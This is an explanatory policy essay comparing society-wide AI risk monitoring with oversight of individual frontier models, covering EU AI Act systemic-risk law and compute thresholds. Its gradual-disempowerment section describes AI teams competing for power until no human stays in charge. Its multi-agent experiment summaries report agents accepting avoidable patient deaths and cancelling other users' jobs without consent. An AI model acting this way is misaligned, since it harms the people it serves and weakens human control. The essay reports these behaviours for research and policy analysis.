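# Should AI governance monitor society-wide risk indicators or individual frontier models?

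## What "systemic risk" means in finance, AI research and EU law

AI governance consists of the laws, standards and voluntary commitments that governments and companies use to try to limit harm from artificial intelligence. The rules that bind developers of the most capable systems mostly apply to one model at a time. When a model crosses a legal threshold, its developer tests it and reports the results, and a regulator may demand changes. Some researchers think this approach is too narrow because the gravest harms may build up across many AI systems and the institutions that rely on them. They argue that governments should track the condition of society much as financial regulators track that of the banking system.

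The risks a regulator can detect depend on what it monitors. Testers can find out before release whether a model gives real help to someone who wants to make a pathogen, which no national statistic would reveal until people fell ill. But no test of a model can show whether employers across a country have stopped hiring graduates, or whether most of its banks now rely on the same two models for lending decisions.

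A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time; "general-purpose" means that it can do many kinds of task and that companies can build it into many products. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and a compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a model faces legal duties or scrutiny. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, especially whether it can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network. A society-wide indicator, such as youth employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, is a repeated measurement of an economy, an institution or a population, used to detect aggregate harm from AI.

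People on both sides of the argument appeal to "systemic risk", and they do not all mean the same thing by it.

### The financial sense

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, where its meaning is fairly settled. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) trace it through the banking literature to a much-cited definition by George Kaufman and Kenneth Scott, the risk that an entire system breaks down rather than just one of its parts. EU law defines it similarly. The regulation that established the European Systemic Risk Board, which oversees the EU's financial system as a whole, refers to a disruption of that system that could seriously damage the internal market and the real economy.

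Such a breakdown is possible because banks are connected. When one bank fails, the banks that lent to it take losses. Depositors at other banks, unsure which will fail next, withdraw their money. Banks that run short of cash sell assets, often the same kinds of bonds and loans, so prices fall and even banks that never dealt with the first one take losses. An inspector who had examined the last bank in the chain a month earlier might have found it sound.

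After the 2008 crisis, regulators gave much more weight to the distinction between microprudential supervision and macroprudential policy. Microprudential supervision concerns the soundness of each firm, such as whether a bank holds enough capital to cover its own likely losses. Macroprudential policy concerns the stability of the whole financial system. The two can conflict, because a bank that sells assets in a falling market to protect its balance sheet is acting prudently, but if every bank does the same, the market collapses. The international Basel III rules therefore include a buffer of extra capital that national authorities can raise for all their banks at once when lending relative to GDP is well above its long-term trend, even if no particular bank has done anything wrong.

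The same reforms also kept regulators watching individual firms. Since 2011 the Financial Stability Board, an international body of central banks, finance ministries and supervisors, has published a list of global systemically important banks, which must hold more capital than others. Regulators score banks for this list on their size, links to other institutions, complexity, cross-border business and how easily others could replace their services. Finance thus has both indicators for the system and a list of firms that could endanger it, and much of a bank's score depends on its relationship to other banks.

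### Structure, accountability and a list of thirteen risks

AI researchers first described a related idea without calling it systemic risk. In their 2019 essay *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe objected to sorting AI risks into misuse, where someone does harm with a system on purpose, and accident, where a system does something its makers did not intend. Both labels focus on the last step in a chain of causes, which suggests that the remedy is to change the person or machine closest to the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structure, meaning the way AI changes the incentives and relations among actors. For example, better sensors and data analysis might make a country's nuclear forces easier to find, so that its leaders feel pressed to strike early in a crisis, even if every system involved works as designed. They also saw a structural cause in an apparent accident,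 the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in 2018. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake, partly because they feared that a jumpy car would look bad beside competitors' cars.

Structural risk in this sense overlaps with systemic risk in the financial sense, but it doesn't require a cascade, such as a bank run that passes losses from one firm to the next. An arms race, for example, creates risk by changing what governments want to do.

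*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts harms to whole societies into six types by who could be held accountable. Some types have an identifiable culprit, such as a developer who ignores known side effects or a state that turns AI into a weapon. The type most relevant to monitoring is diffusion of responsibility, in which many parties build the technology and nobody in particular is accountable for what it does. The paper's example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many firms helped drive American share prices down within minutes. A regulator who had vetted each program separately might have found no reason to prohibit any of them.

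The International AI Safety Report is a review of the evidence by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by some thirty governments. Its January 2025 edition used "systemic risks" as a heading alongside malicious use and malfunctions, and listed six of them: labour-market disruption, the gap between countries in AI research and development, market concentration with its single points of failure, and risks to the environment, privacy and copyright. The report used the term for wider social risks that go beyond the capabilities of individual models, and noted that EU law uses it differently. The 2026 edition kept the heading but covered only labour-market impacts and risks to human autonomy under it, and devoted a section to building society's resilience. Because that edition was limited to risks emerging at the frontier of AI capability, its omission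 of risks such as market concentration does not imply that the evidence for them had weakened.

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) provides the broadest inventory. It lists 13 categories of risk and 50 sources that contribute to them, drawn from 86 documents selected from 1,452 unique search results. Some categories could concern a single dangerous model, such as loss of control over AI systems, or AI that makes nuclear and biological weapons more effective. Others describe the state of a society, such as eroding trust in democratic institutions, concentration of economic and military power, large-scale discrimination and irreversible change to social norms. The sources are similarly mixed. They include deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share human goals during development; algorithmic monoculture, in which many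 institutions depend on the same few models; and the difficulty of perceiving and measuring harm that arrives slowly.

Uuk and colleagues conclude that systemic risks are usually cumulative and resemble climate change more than a sudden event. One of them, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, has developed this idea elsewhere into an "accumulative" account of existential risk. The evidence for the conclusion is thin. The taxonomy records how academics describe such risks, and the team takes no view on whether the descriptions are plausible. Many of the 86 documents had not been peer reviewed, and the categories come from a rapid first reading, with fuller coding still to follow. The search terms also went well beyond "systemic risk" to include "existential risk", "structural harm" and "societal impact", which partly explains why the taxonomy is so broad.

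The team also knowingly departs from the financial meaning of "systemic". They apply the word to any large-scale threat to a society, whether or not failure spreads through connections. They present this as the EU AI Act's definition, but the Act adds a further condition, which several of the thirteen categories may not meet.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, made systemic risk a legal category for AI models. Article 3(65) requires the risk to be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along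 the value chain, from the model into the products that other companies build on it.

Under Article 51, a model falls into the category if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes it has once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission can also designate a model based on the criteria in Annex XIII, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. These criteria include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, and training compute (Prighter, *Annex XIII*), as well as benchmark results and the number of users. The developer of a model in the category must evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, and report serious incidents.

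The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission received in July 2025, sets out procedures for meeting these duties. It specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capability; and harmful manipulation. According to Hacker and colleagues, this was a compromise between drafters who wanted to concentrate on extreme dangers and others who wanted equal weight for fundamental rights. Signatories must also look for further systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, though it is uncertain how much effect this requirement will have. The Code's legal weight is disputed. Hacker and colleagues write that developers who follow it benefit from a presumption of conformity with the law. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act – Implementation timeline*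 (2025), in its version of October 2026, reserves that presumption for harmonised technical standards, which the Commission had not yet requested for general-purpose models.

The European definition looks odd beside the financial one. Hacker and colleagues argue that decades of research on banks located systemic risk in the interaction of components, whereas the European definition rests on the properties of a single component. Other scholars they cite place the Act's concept at the micro or middle level. In the terms of bank supervision, the rule is microprudential, although "systemic risk" is a macroprudential term.

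Hacker and colleagues object mainly to the word "specific". If it means that only advanced models pose that kind of risk, very little qualifies, since older models can also assist with cyberattacks or disinformation. If it means only that advanced models have the capability in question, nearly everything qualifies, including ordinary text generation. They think the legal materials favour a reading in between, on which a risk is systemic when the most advanced models make it markedly greater than lesser models do. But better models produce fewer hallucinations, the false statements that language models make with confidence. A 2024 study they cite measured a rate of 40 percent for GPT-3.5 and 29 percent for the more capable GPT-4. Under the middle reading, it is therefore hard to call hallucinations specific to the best models, however much damage they do across millions of conversations. A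 model can also lose its systemic status because rivals have overtaken it, even though the model and its uses have not changed.

Hacker and colleagues would rather ask where a failure arises, and they distinguish four levels:

- a single model or platform on which a great many services depend, so that one bias turns up in hiring, lending and content moderation together;
- several models that fail in step, as when financial firms deploy models with similar training data and all react to stress in the same way;
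- a model inside a large platform, whose recommendation system spreads and amplifies what the model produces;
- a model inside an institution such as a police force, where predictions from biased records steer resources and entrench the bias.

An evaluation of one model could reveal the shared bias but not the herding or the amplification, because those depend on what surrounds the model.

They argue that an older EU law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), does better. It imposes duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The DSA lists the risks these companies must assess instead of giving a general definition of systemic risk. The listed risks are the spread of illegal content; effects on fundamental rights; effects on elections, public debate and public security; and effects on minors, public health and gender-based violence. The duties apply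 even if a platform is less advanced than its rivals, and nobody has to show that it affects the market.

Events in 2026 seem to support them. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission opened an investigation under the DSA in January, after manipulated sexual images appeared on X, the social network with the Grok chatbot built into it. The case is weaker evidence than it might have been, because the Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Legislators then amended the AI Act, without needing the concept of systemic risk, to ban systems that generate such material from 2 December 2026.

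Critics whom Hacker and colleagues review object that the DSA's open list of systemic risks, without a definition, leaves the term's meaning to political pressure and bargaining with the platforms. Hacker and colleagues' alternative is similarly loose. They apply it to discrimination, hallucinations and environmental damage and find all three systemic, but they give no numerical threshold at which a widespread harm becomes systemic. Another weakness of the DSA is that each company assesses the risks of its own service, although Article 35 adds a yearly overview of the most prominent risks across platforms.

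The AI Act's use of "systemic risk" also has considerable merit. Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, covers major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias and disinformation. It also covers an event that sets off a chain reaction through a whole city or field of activity, which is very close to the financial meaning of the term. A recital creates no duty by itself, but officials and courts use it to interpret the Act's articles. In its published questions and answers, the European Commission likewise treats large-scale harm as a systemic risk, whether it comes from the most advanced models or from others "that have an equivalent impact".

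The Commission's power to designate models gives this breadth some practical effect. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a protein-design model, although its training took only 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. Wide use could also be a ground for designation. Under Annex XIII, a model is presumed to have a high market impact once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) propose that larger developers report their monthly user numbers. They worry that a popular model with a political or cultural slant can gradually shift opinion, even if it is not at the frontier. They do not expect reach alone to cause a catastrophe, but they think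 its harms are almost certainly occurring already.

Röttger and colleagues set aside labour market disruption because it comes from the wide use of AI in general, while the Act regulates specific models. This exclusion matters more for monitoring than the proposal itself. It means that a risk both editions of the International AI Safety Report class as systemic falls outside even a broad reading of the EU's category.

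Hacker and colleagues concede that legislators may sensibly limit duties to certain models based on training compute, benchmark score, release date or company size. Such limits can spare small firms, give everyone a clear rule, and direct enforcement to where danger is most likely. They object to writing the limit into the definition of systemic risk, because that implies other models cannot cause it. On this view, a compute threshold is a defensible way to allocate inspections, but it leaves open who is responsible for risks from models below it.

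### The threshold and its enforcement in late 2026

The threshold remains 10²⁵ FLOP, and the September paper *Beyond Training* (2026) lists it as in force. Article 51(3), reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to the update that experts and EU governments were urging.

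An internal note from earlier in the year included a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities and lowered the priority of work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to a summary in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The criteria matter more to the choice between monitoring models and monitoring society. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP. That would reduce the number of models covered without changing what the category means, whether or not compute is a good proxy for danger.

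Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission's AI Office can now request documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and require developers to reduce risks, and fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The office can also have a model withdrawn from the market. The European Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that it prefers to start with technical dialogue with developers and to use these powers only when dialogue is not enough. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It is doubtful that the office has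 enough staff for this work. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain that judged the planned staffing inadequate and called for at least 160 people working on general-purpose models by 2030.

Even so, among twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, only the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). The same study found that its sample lacked a mechanism for adding up related incidents that each fall below the reporting threshold, a gap Gomez and colleagues had already identified when comparing the EU's incident-reporting rules with California's.

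## The case for monitoring society as a whole

Supporters of society-wide monitoring think incidents too small to report can matter, because they doubt that these incidents will stay small and separate. They think society could grow more fragile through its use of AI even if every model on the market passed its tests.

### Catastrophe by accumulation

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) develops this view for the extreme case of existential risk, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity could never recover. Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses about how AI might cause it. On the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is one abrupt, large-scale event. The standard example is a superintelligent system that seizes the world's resources to make paperclips and eliminates the people who might switch it off. On the accumulative hypothesis,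 smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience, its capacity to withstand and recover from harm, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

Her causal steps come from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a connected whole affect each other. The first step is a disturbance, perhaps a software bug in one model. The disturbance spreads when other systems rely on the faulty output, much as a trading error at one firm can set off automated responses at others. The effects then compound, either because each system builds on the last one's errors or because the errors feed back to their source and grow with every cycle. In Kasirzadeh's political example, a government watches its citizens more closely, they resist, it watches them more closely still, and democratic institutions weaken. Finally, the system reaches a critical threshold, where a small push is enough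 to change its whole state.

Both hypotheses involve these steps. In the decisive case, a single superintelligence causes the disturbance, reaches almost every part of society and meets no effective check. In the accumulative case, many ordinary AI systems cause disturbances, each in a different part of society. The damage builds up because these parts overlap and society gradually loses its ability to correct itself.

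Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040, called "the perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then, automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible. An AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and people who no longer trust any source of information riot. Governments are too busy at home to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

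The story partly supports model testing, since its trigger is the kind of attack that capability evaluations look for. But an evaluation can't measure the condition of the society under attack, and according to Kasirzadeh, that condition determines whether people recover.

Kasirzadeh considers two objections. One is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, so a collapse is not yet an existential catastrophe. She replies that no earlier civilisation was as tightly connected as ours, and points to COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows that a shock can now reach everyone, but most economies recovered from it, and her hypothesis requires a collapse from which they could not recover. The case for monitoring does not depend much on this, because she also allows for a weaker reading on which harms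 accumulate into a catastrophe short of an existential one, and governments would want warning of that too.

The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the combined effect of many small disruptions may be too complex to track or predict. Kasirzadeh treats this complexity as a reason to monitor, because a simple model would leave out the interactions that matter. But needing a warning signal doesn't mean that one exists, and she lists which signals would reveal that a system is close to a critical threshold as an open question.

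Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that Kasirzadeh considers only feedback that makes things worse, so that society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. This is slightly unfair, as Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries. But the complaint matters for monitoring, because a monitor that recorded only harms would miss a public backlash that was already correcting them. Jedlička also stresses that people respond to what they believe about a situation, as in a bank run. A published index of social fragility could therefore conceivably start a panic.

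Kasirzadeh proposes two tiers of governance. For decisive risks, she wants central oversight of advanced AI modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring, strict development protocols and coordinated emergency response. For accumulative risks, she wants a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share data on emerging patterns, as financial regulators do. She sets no threshold values, so regulators would have to derive them from risk assessments, past trends and expert opinion, and keep revising them. She also calls for computer simulations of how AI harms interact. Until someone has built such simulations and checked them against real events, a body monitoring one sector could report that conditions were getting worse but not how much worse they could safely get.

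*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) divides the work in a similar way. Because no single agent causes a gradual loss of control, much of the work of managing it concerns how society adopts AI and whether people can still meet their basic needs, rather than the model itself.

### Institutions that no longer need people

In *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a path that, unlike Kasirzadeh's, might never include a crash. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well because they needed people to function. Firms need workers and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, all of whom can withhold their cooperation. If AI does this work better and more cheaply, institutions lose a large part of their reason to look after people.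 A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to give its citizens a say, a problem familiar from countries funded by oil.

Decisions can shift from people to AI without anyone planning it. A company that keeps people in charge of decisions its competitors have automated may lose its customers, and competing governments face similar pressure.

The economy, the state and the culture can normally correct one another. Voters can have the state restrain companies, and a free press can expose the state's abuses. Kulveit and colleagues worry that all three will need people less at the same time, and that as people lose influence over one, they will find it harder to keep influence over the others. Wealth from AI buys influence over law. States gain new means of shaping opinion, which makes it harder for citizens to organise. In a culture full of machine-made content, handing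 over decisions may come to seem normal. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a partly critical response, particularly praises the cultural argument: until now cultures have had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive, and AI would remove that constraint.

No capability evaluation would detect the process, because each model might be doing exactly what its owner wants. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want to track how much influence people still have. They suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from human labour, and the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. They would also measure AI's role in producing what people read and watch, making policy, and running the legal system. Statistical offices already publish labour's share of income, but other items are much harder to count. For example, if a manager approves an AI system's recommendation in ten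 seconds, it is unclear who made the decision.

The main published objection is that the argument implicitly depends on AI being misaligned, meaning that it doesn't do what people want. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes this objection and rates these paths as much less worrying than AI that deliberately seeks power. It argues that if AI faithfully served its owners, shareholders and officials would use it to hold on to their power, as powerful people usually do.

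Defenders reply that companies and ministries build and deploy most AI, and that these organisations are less aligned with human interests than they look. AI that serves an organisation perfectly can make it less dependent on the people inside it. For example, suppose two teams of people and AI are competing. One tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible, and the other adds the condition that its human members must stay in charge. The first team may win and end up with no human in charge. Critics answer that an aligned AI could compete just as hard for the second team and still leave the final decisions to its human members. The strength of the defenders' argument therefore depends largely on whether keeping people in control puts a team at a disadvantage only once, or again with each new generation of AI.

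The objection weakens the claim of existential risk more than the case for indicators. Even if the critics are right, a small number of owners and officials might keep control, and everyone else would have good reason to want their own declining influence measured. It is less clear whether measurement would lead to a remedy. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, and 80,000 Hours, in *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile for people choosing careers, also finds it unclear what anyone could do.

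*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI. An indicator that counted only fully automated work would detect this competition late.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. People can lose this ability through disruption alone, without any AI gaining control. Control requires a working loop of sensing, decision and intervention. Society-wide indicators are part of sensing, which the paper says can fail in several ways, including when data are too coarse or indicators lag behind events. Even a perfect indicator would achieve nothing if the institutions that received it could not decide or act.

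### Groups of AI agents

The arguments so far all rest on reasoning and hypothetical scenarios. Experiments with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, can test one small part of the case, which is whether good behaviour by individual agents carries over to a group.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation by Lewis Hammond and many co-authors, distinguishes three ways a group of agents can fail. In miscoordination, agents with compatible goals get in each other's way. In conflict, agents have different goals and fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate in ways that harm others, as when pricing programs keep prices high together.

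*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine running on the same model. Each had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500, but a patient with undetected sepsis dies. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No program can do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients have sepsis, and treating 27 of them brings the average to $1,445 even if everyone else is discharged. The agents therefore had to decide how many deaths to accept to lower the cost.

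Teams sacrificed more cases than the single agent did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, teams caught a share of cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles that are popular but not misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A tester could not have predicted how a team would perform from how the model behaved alone, or how it would perform on one task from its results on the other.

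The cause seems to be how the team divided the work. A project manager split the program into eight modules and gave one to each coder. Teams were less likely than a single agent to run the finished program on real data, and when an agent on a team did notice that the program missed sick patients, the agent was less likely to try to fix it. Srinivasan and colleagues estimate that these differences account for 84 percent of the gap on the sepsis task, though the link was weaker for news articles. Critch and Russell described the same diffusion of responsibility in whole societies. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most dependable remedy was to give one coder authority over the safety of the whole program and have the manager write down the safety requirements first.

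In that experiment all the agents shared a goal. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, gave each agent a different person to serve and had the agents draw on a common resource. Their 77 scenarios cover four settings: researchers with a joint computing budget, programmers queuing to merge code before a release, urgent patients at a fully booked clinic, and groups ordering food or booking travel. They ran up to five models from three developers in each setting, and compared teams whose agents could message one another with a single coordinator that served everybody. The results for two Claude models were as follows:

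| Setting | Measure | Opus 5 team | Opus 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of best achievable value | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Code queue | Share of best achievable value | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic | Urgent patient booked in time, displaced patient rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

In the food and travel groups, the coordinator honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

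The teams failed in different ways. As groups sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back others' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually produced more total value than runs without it, so an indicator that recorded only total value would have shown them as successes.

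With stricter booking instructions, the clinic teams overtook the coordinator, and Opus 5 reached 95.3 percent. But each setting needed its own fix. Paliskara and colleagues also point out that agents that happen to share a resource may have no team leader.

Traffic offers a clearer case of individually sensible choices producing a bad overall result. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports an experiment in which 50 GPT agents chose between two roads. Adding one sentence, which warned that others might follow a routing tip, made the agents crowd onto the same road and raised their average travel time from 64 to 95 minutes. Any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes if it alone had switched. In mixed groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the people increasingly took the emptier road and averaged 44 minutes,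 while the agents averaged 80. Agents from two other model families leaned the same way but did not all settle on one road, so the size of the effect depends on the model.

These experiments have limits. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, and both they and Paliskara and colleagues used Claude models to classify some of the agents' behaviour. None of the three studies was designed to test collusion. More importantly, the researchers found these failures in a laboratory, so a regulator could require developers to test groups of agents before release. That would extend model-level oversight without any statistics about society. The case for monitoring society is stronger where nobody decides which agents interact, such as in a market or on a booking site where agents from many companies meet in combinations that no developer could have tested.

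### Google DeepMind's three layers

Google DeepMind researchers called for wider testing before such agents were common. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Laura Weidinger and colleagues divided evaluation into three layers. The capability layer covers what a system produces, such as how often it states falsehoods. The human-interaction layer covers what happens when people use it, including whether they believe the falsehoods. The systemic-impact layer covers the effect on society, such as whether public trust in information declines. The researchers surveyed existing evaluations and found that the great majority tested only capability.

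Research on interaction has since grown, as the work on chatbot users and mixed traffic shows, but it is expensive. Running 74 of Paliskara and colleagues' scenarios once with an Opus 5 team means processing about 3.4 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, and they think most researchers can't yet afford such experiments. More money for laboratory work would only partly help in measuring systemic impact, because a simulation of fifty drivers can reveal a tendency to herd but can't show whether a country's trust in its institutions has fallen.

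## The case for overseeing frontier models individually

A survey can record a fall in public trust only after it has happened. That delay is tolerable when harm builds slowly and governments still have time to reverse it. Supporters of model-level oversight worry mostly about harms that governments would not have time to reverse, such as a pathogen that someone designs with a model's help.

Testers can assess a model before it does any damage. They can give it the tools for an attack and measure how far it gets without harming anyone. If the result is alarming, a regulator can order the developer to add safeguards or withdraw the model, as the EU's AI Office now can. When graduate hiring falls, a regulator has no single company to give orders to, because thousands of employers each made their own decision. And if Kasirzadeh's decisive hypothesis is right, statistics on jobs and trust might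 look normal until a catastrophe happens.

Inspectors who start with developers also have far less to inspect, because few companies can afford to train frontier models, while a vast number of organisations use them. A developer that fixes a fault in its model also fixes it for every product built on that model.

The argument has two weak points. Holding back one model protects society only until someone else builds an equally capable one, so the protection lasts only while the capability stays expensive to build. Companies and hobbyists also release a great many models, and regulators have to know which ones to examine. Existing laws mostly use training compute to select them, and researchers disagree about whether they should.

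### Compute as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest defence of the practice. It starts from scaling laws, the observed pattern that language models trained with more compute have lower "loss", meaning that they predict text more accurately. Models with lower loss tend to perform better on practical tasks. More capable models can do more harm if someone misuses them or if they pursue goals that nobody intended. People also rely on them more, so their failures do more damage.

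The practical advantages of compute thresholds matter at least as much to the argument. A developer can estimate the compute for a training run from the model's design and the quantity of data before the run begins, early enough to protect the model from theft during training. The company that rents out the chips can check the total without seeing the model's design or data. Cheating is hard because a developer that cuts compute without improving its methods gets a weaker model. A developer could, by contrast, lower a benchmark score on purpose and keep the capability. A high threshold also spares universities and start-ups, because large runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of a run at about $70 million for 10²⁶ operations and $7 million for 10²⁵.

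Heim and Koessler call compute "only a very crude proxy" for risk. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. They would therefore use a compute threshold only to pick out models that deserve a closer look. The developer of such a model would notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks, and the results would determine which safeguards it needs. The developer could drop early precautions, such as extra security around the model, if they turned out to be unnecessary. Heim and Koessler compare this to the practice of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which begins a full ecological assessment only if the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level. They would keep most AI rules independent of compute, since bias in a hiring tool depends on how an employer uses it, and a model of any size can infringe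 copyright.

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker's main evidence is that small models were catching up with larger ones. On a public leaderboard, the best models with fewer than 13 billion parameters went from an average score of about 39 percent to about 77 percent in two years. One model with 8 billion parameters easily beat an older one with 176 billion. Hooker attributes these gains to cleaner data, training on the output of larger models, and techniques that let a model search for information or reason at greater length when someone uses it.

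However, these comparisons use parameter counts rather than compute. Training a small model on a huge amount of text can take more compute than training a large one on little, so the comparisons overstate how much the link between compute and performance has weakened.

Her other objections don't depend on the leaderboard. Researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, and no government had justified choosing a threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations over some other number. Developers can also exploit loose definitions. For example, the 2023 US executive order set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained primarily on biological sequences, which a developer could avoid by keeping such data below half of the total. One protein model had used six times that much compute without looking clearly more dangerous than its predecessors.

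Hooker recommends a threshold that adjusts each year to a percentile of newly released models, and an index of several measures instead of compute alone. She also wants standard rules for counting operations. Because governments are short of technical staff and models already in use do harm, she wants governments to say which future risks justify their attention.

Both sides treat compute as an imperfect proxy, want other measures used alongside it, and expect any fixed threshold to go out of date. Hooker grants that a count of operations doesn't vary with the hardware and that cloud companies could help to check it. Heim and Koessler discuss tying the threshold to the largest training run of the day. Such a threshold would rise with the leading models, so a capability that justified scrutiny one year could escape it the next, even though it was no less dangerous.

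Heim and Koessler object that Hooker misdescribes laws that use compute mainly to trigger scrutiny. Their objection answers one of her examples, in which two models have used the same compute but only one has had safety training. Regulators would examine both models and should be able to tell them apart. The objection doesn't answer her worry about dangerous models below the compute threshold, which a regulator relying on compute alone would never examine.

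Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually over a long period, whereas Hooker thought it was already changing fast.

### Compute and capability in 2026

Hooker was closer to the truth about the speed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. In a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) says the totals include the reinforcement learning that follows the first stage of training. A commenter pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since Kaplan's claim covers only "most" models. A model trained with under 10²⁶ operations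 can also be well above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, so Kaplan's statement doesn't show that any Claude model falls below it.

Kaplan adds that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. This qualifies Heim and Koessler's claim that outsiders can verify compute. Outsiders probably can when a cloud company or the developer opens its records, but they have estimated compute poorly without those records.

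A fixed compute threshold can quickly stop covering capabilities it once covered. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that first required 10²⁶ FLOP requires about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two. It drops below the EU's threshold after roughly fifteen months. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the cost of the run falls from $70 million to about $2 million over the two years, even if chips get no cheaper. The sixfold rate is an average, and efficiency may improve faster or slower for a particular capability. But even if efficiency only tripled each year, the capability would drop below the threshold in a little over two years.

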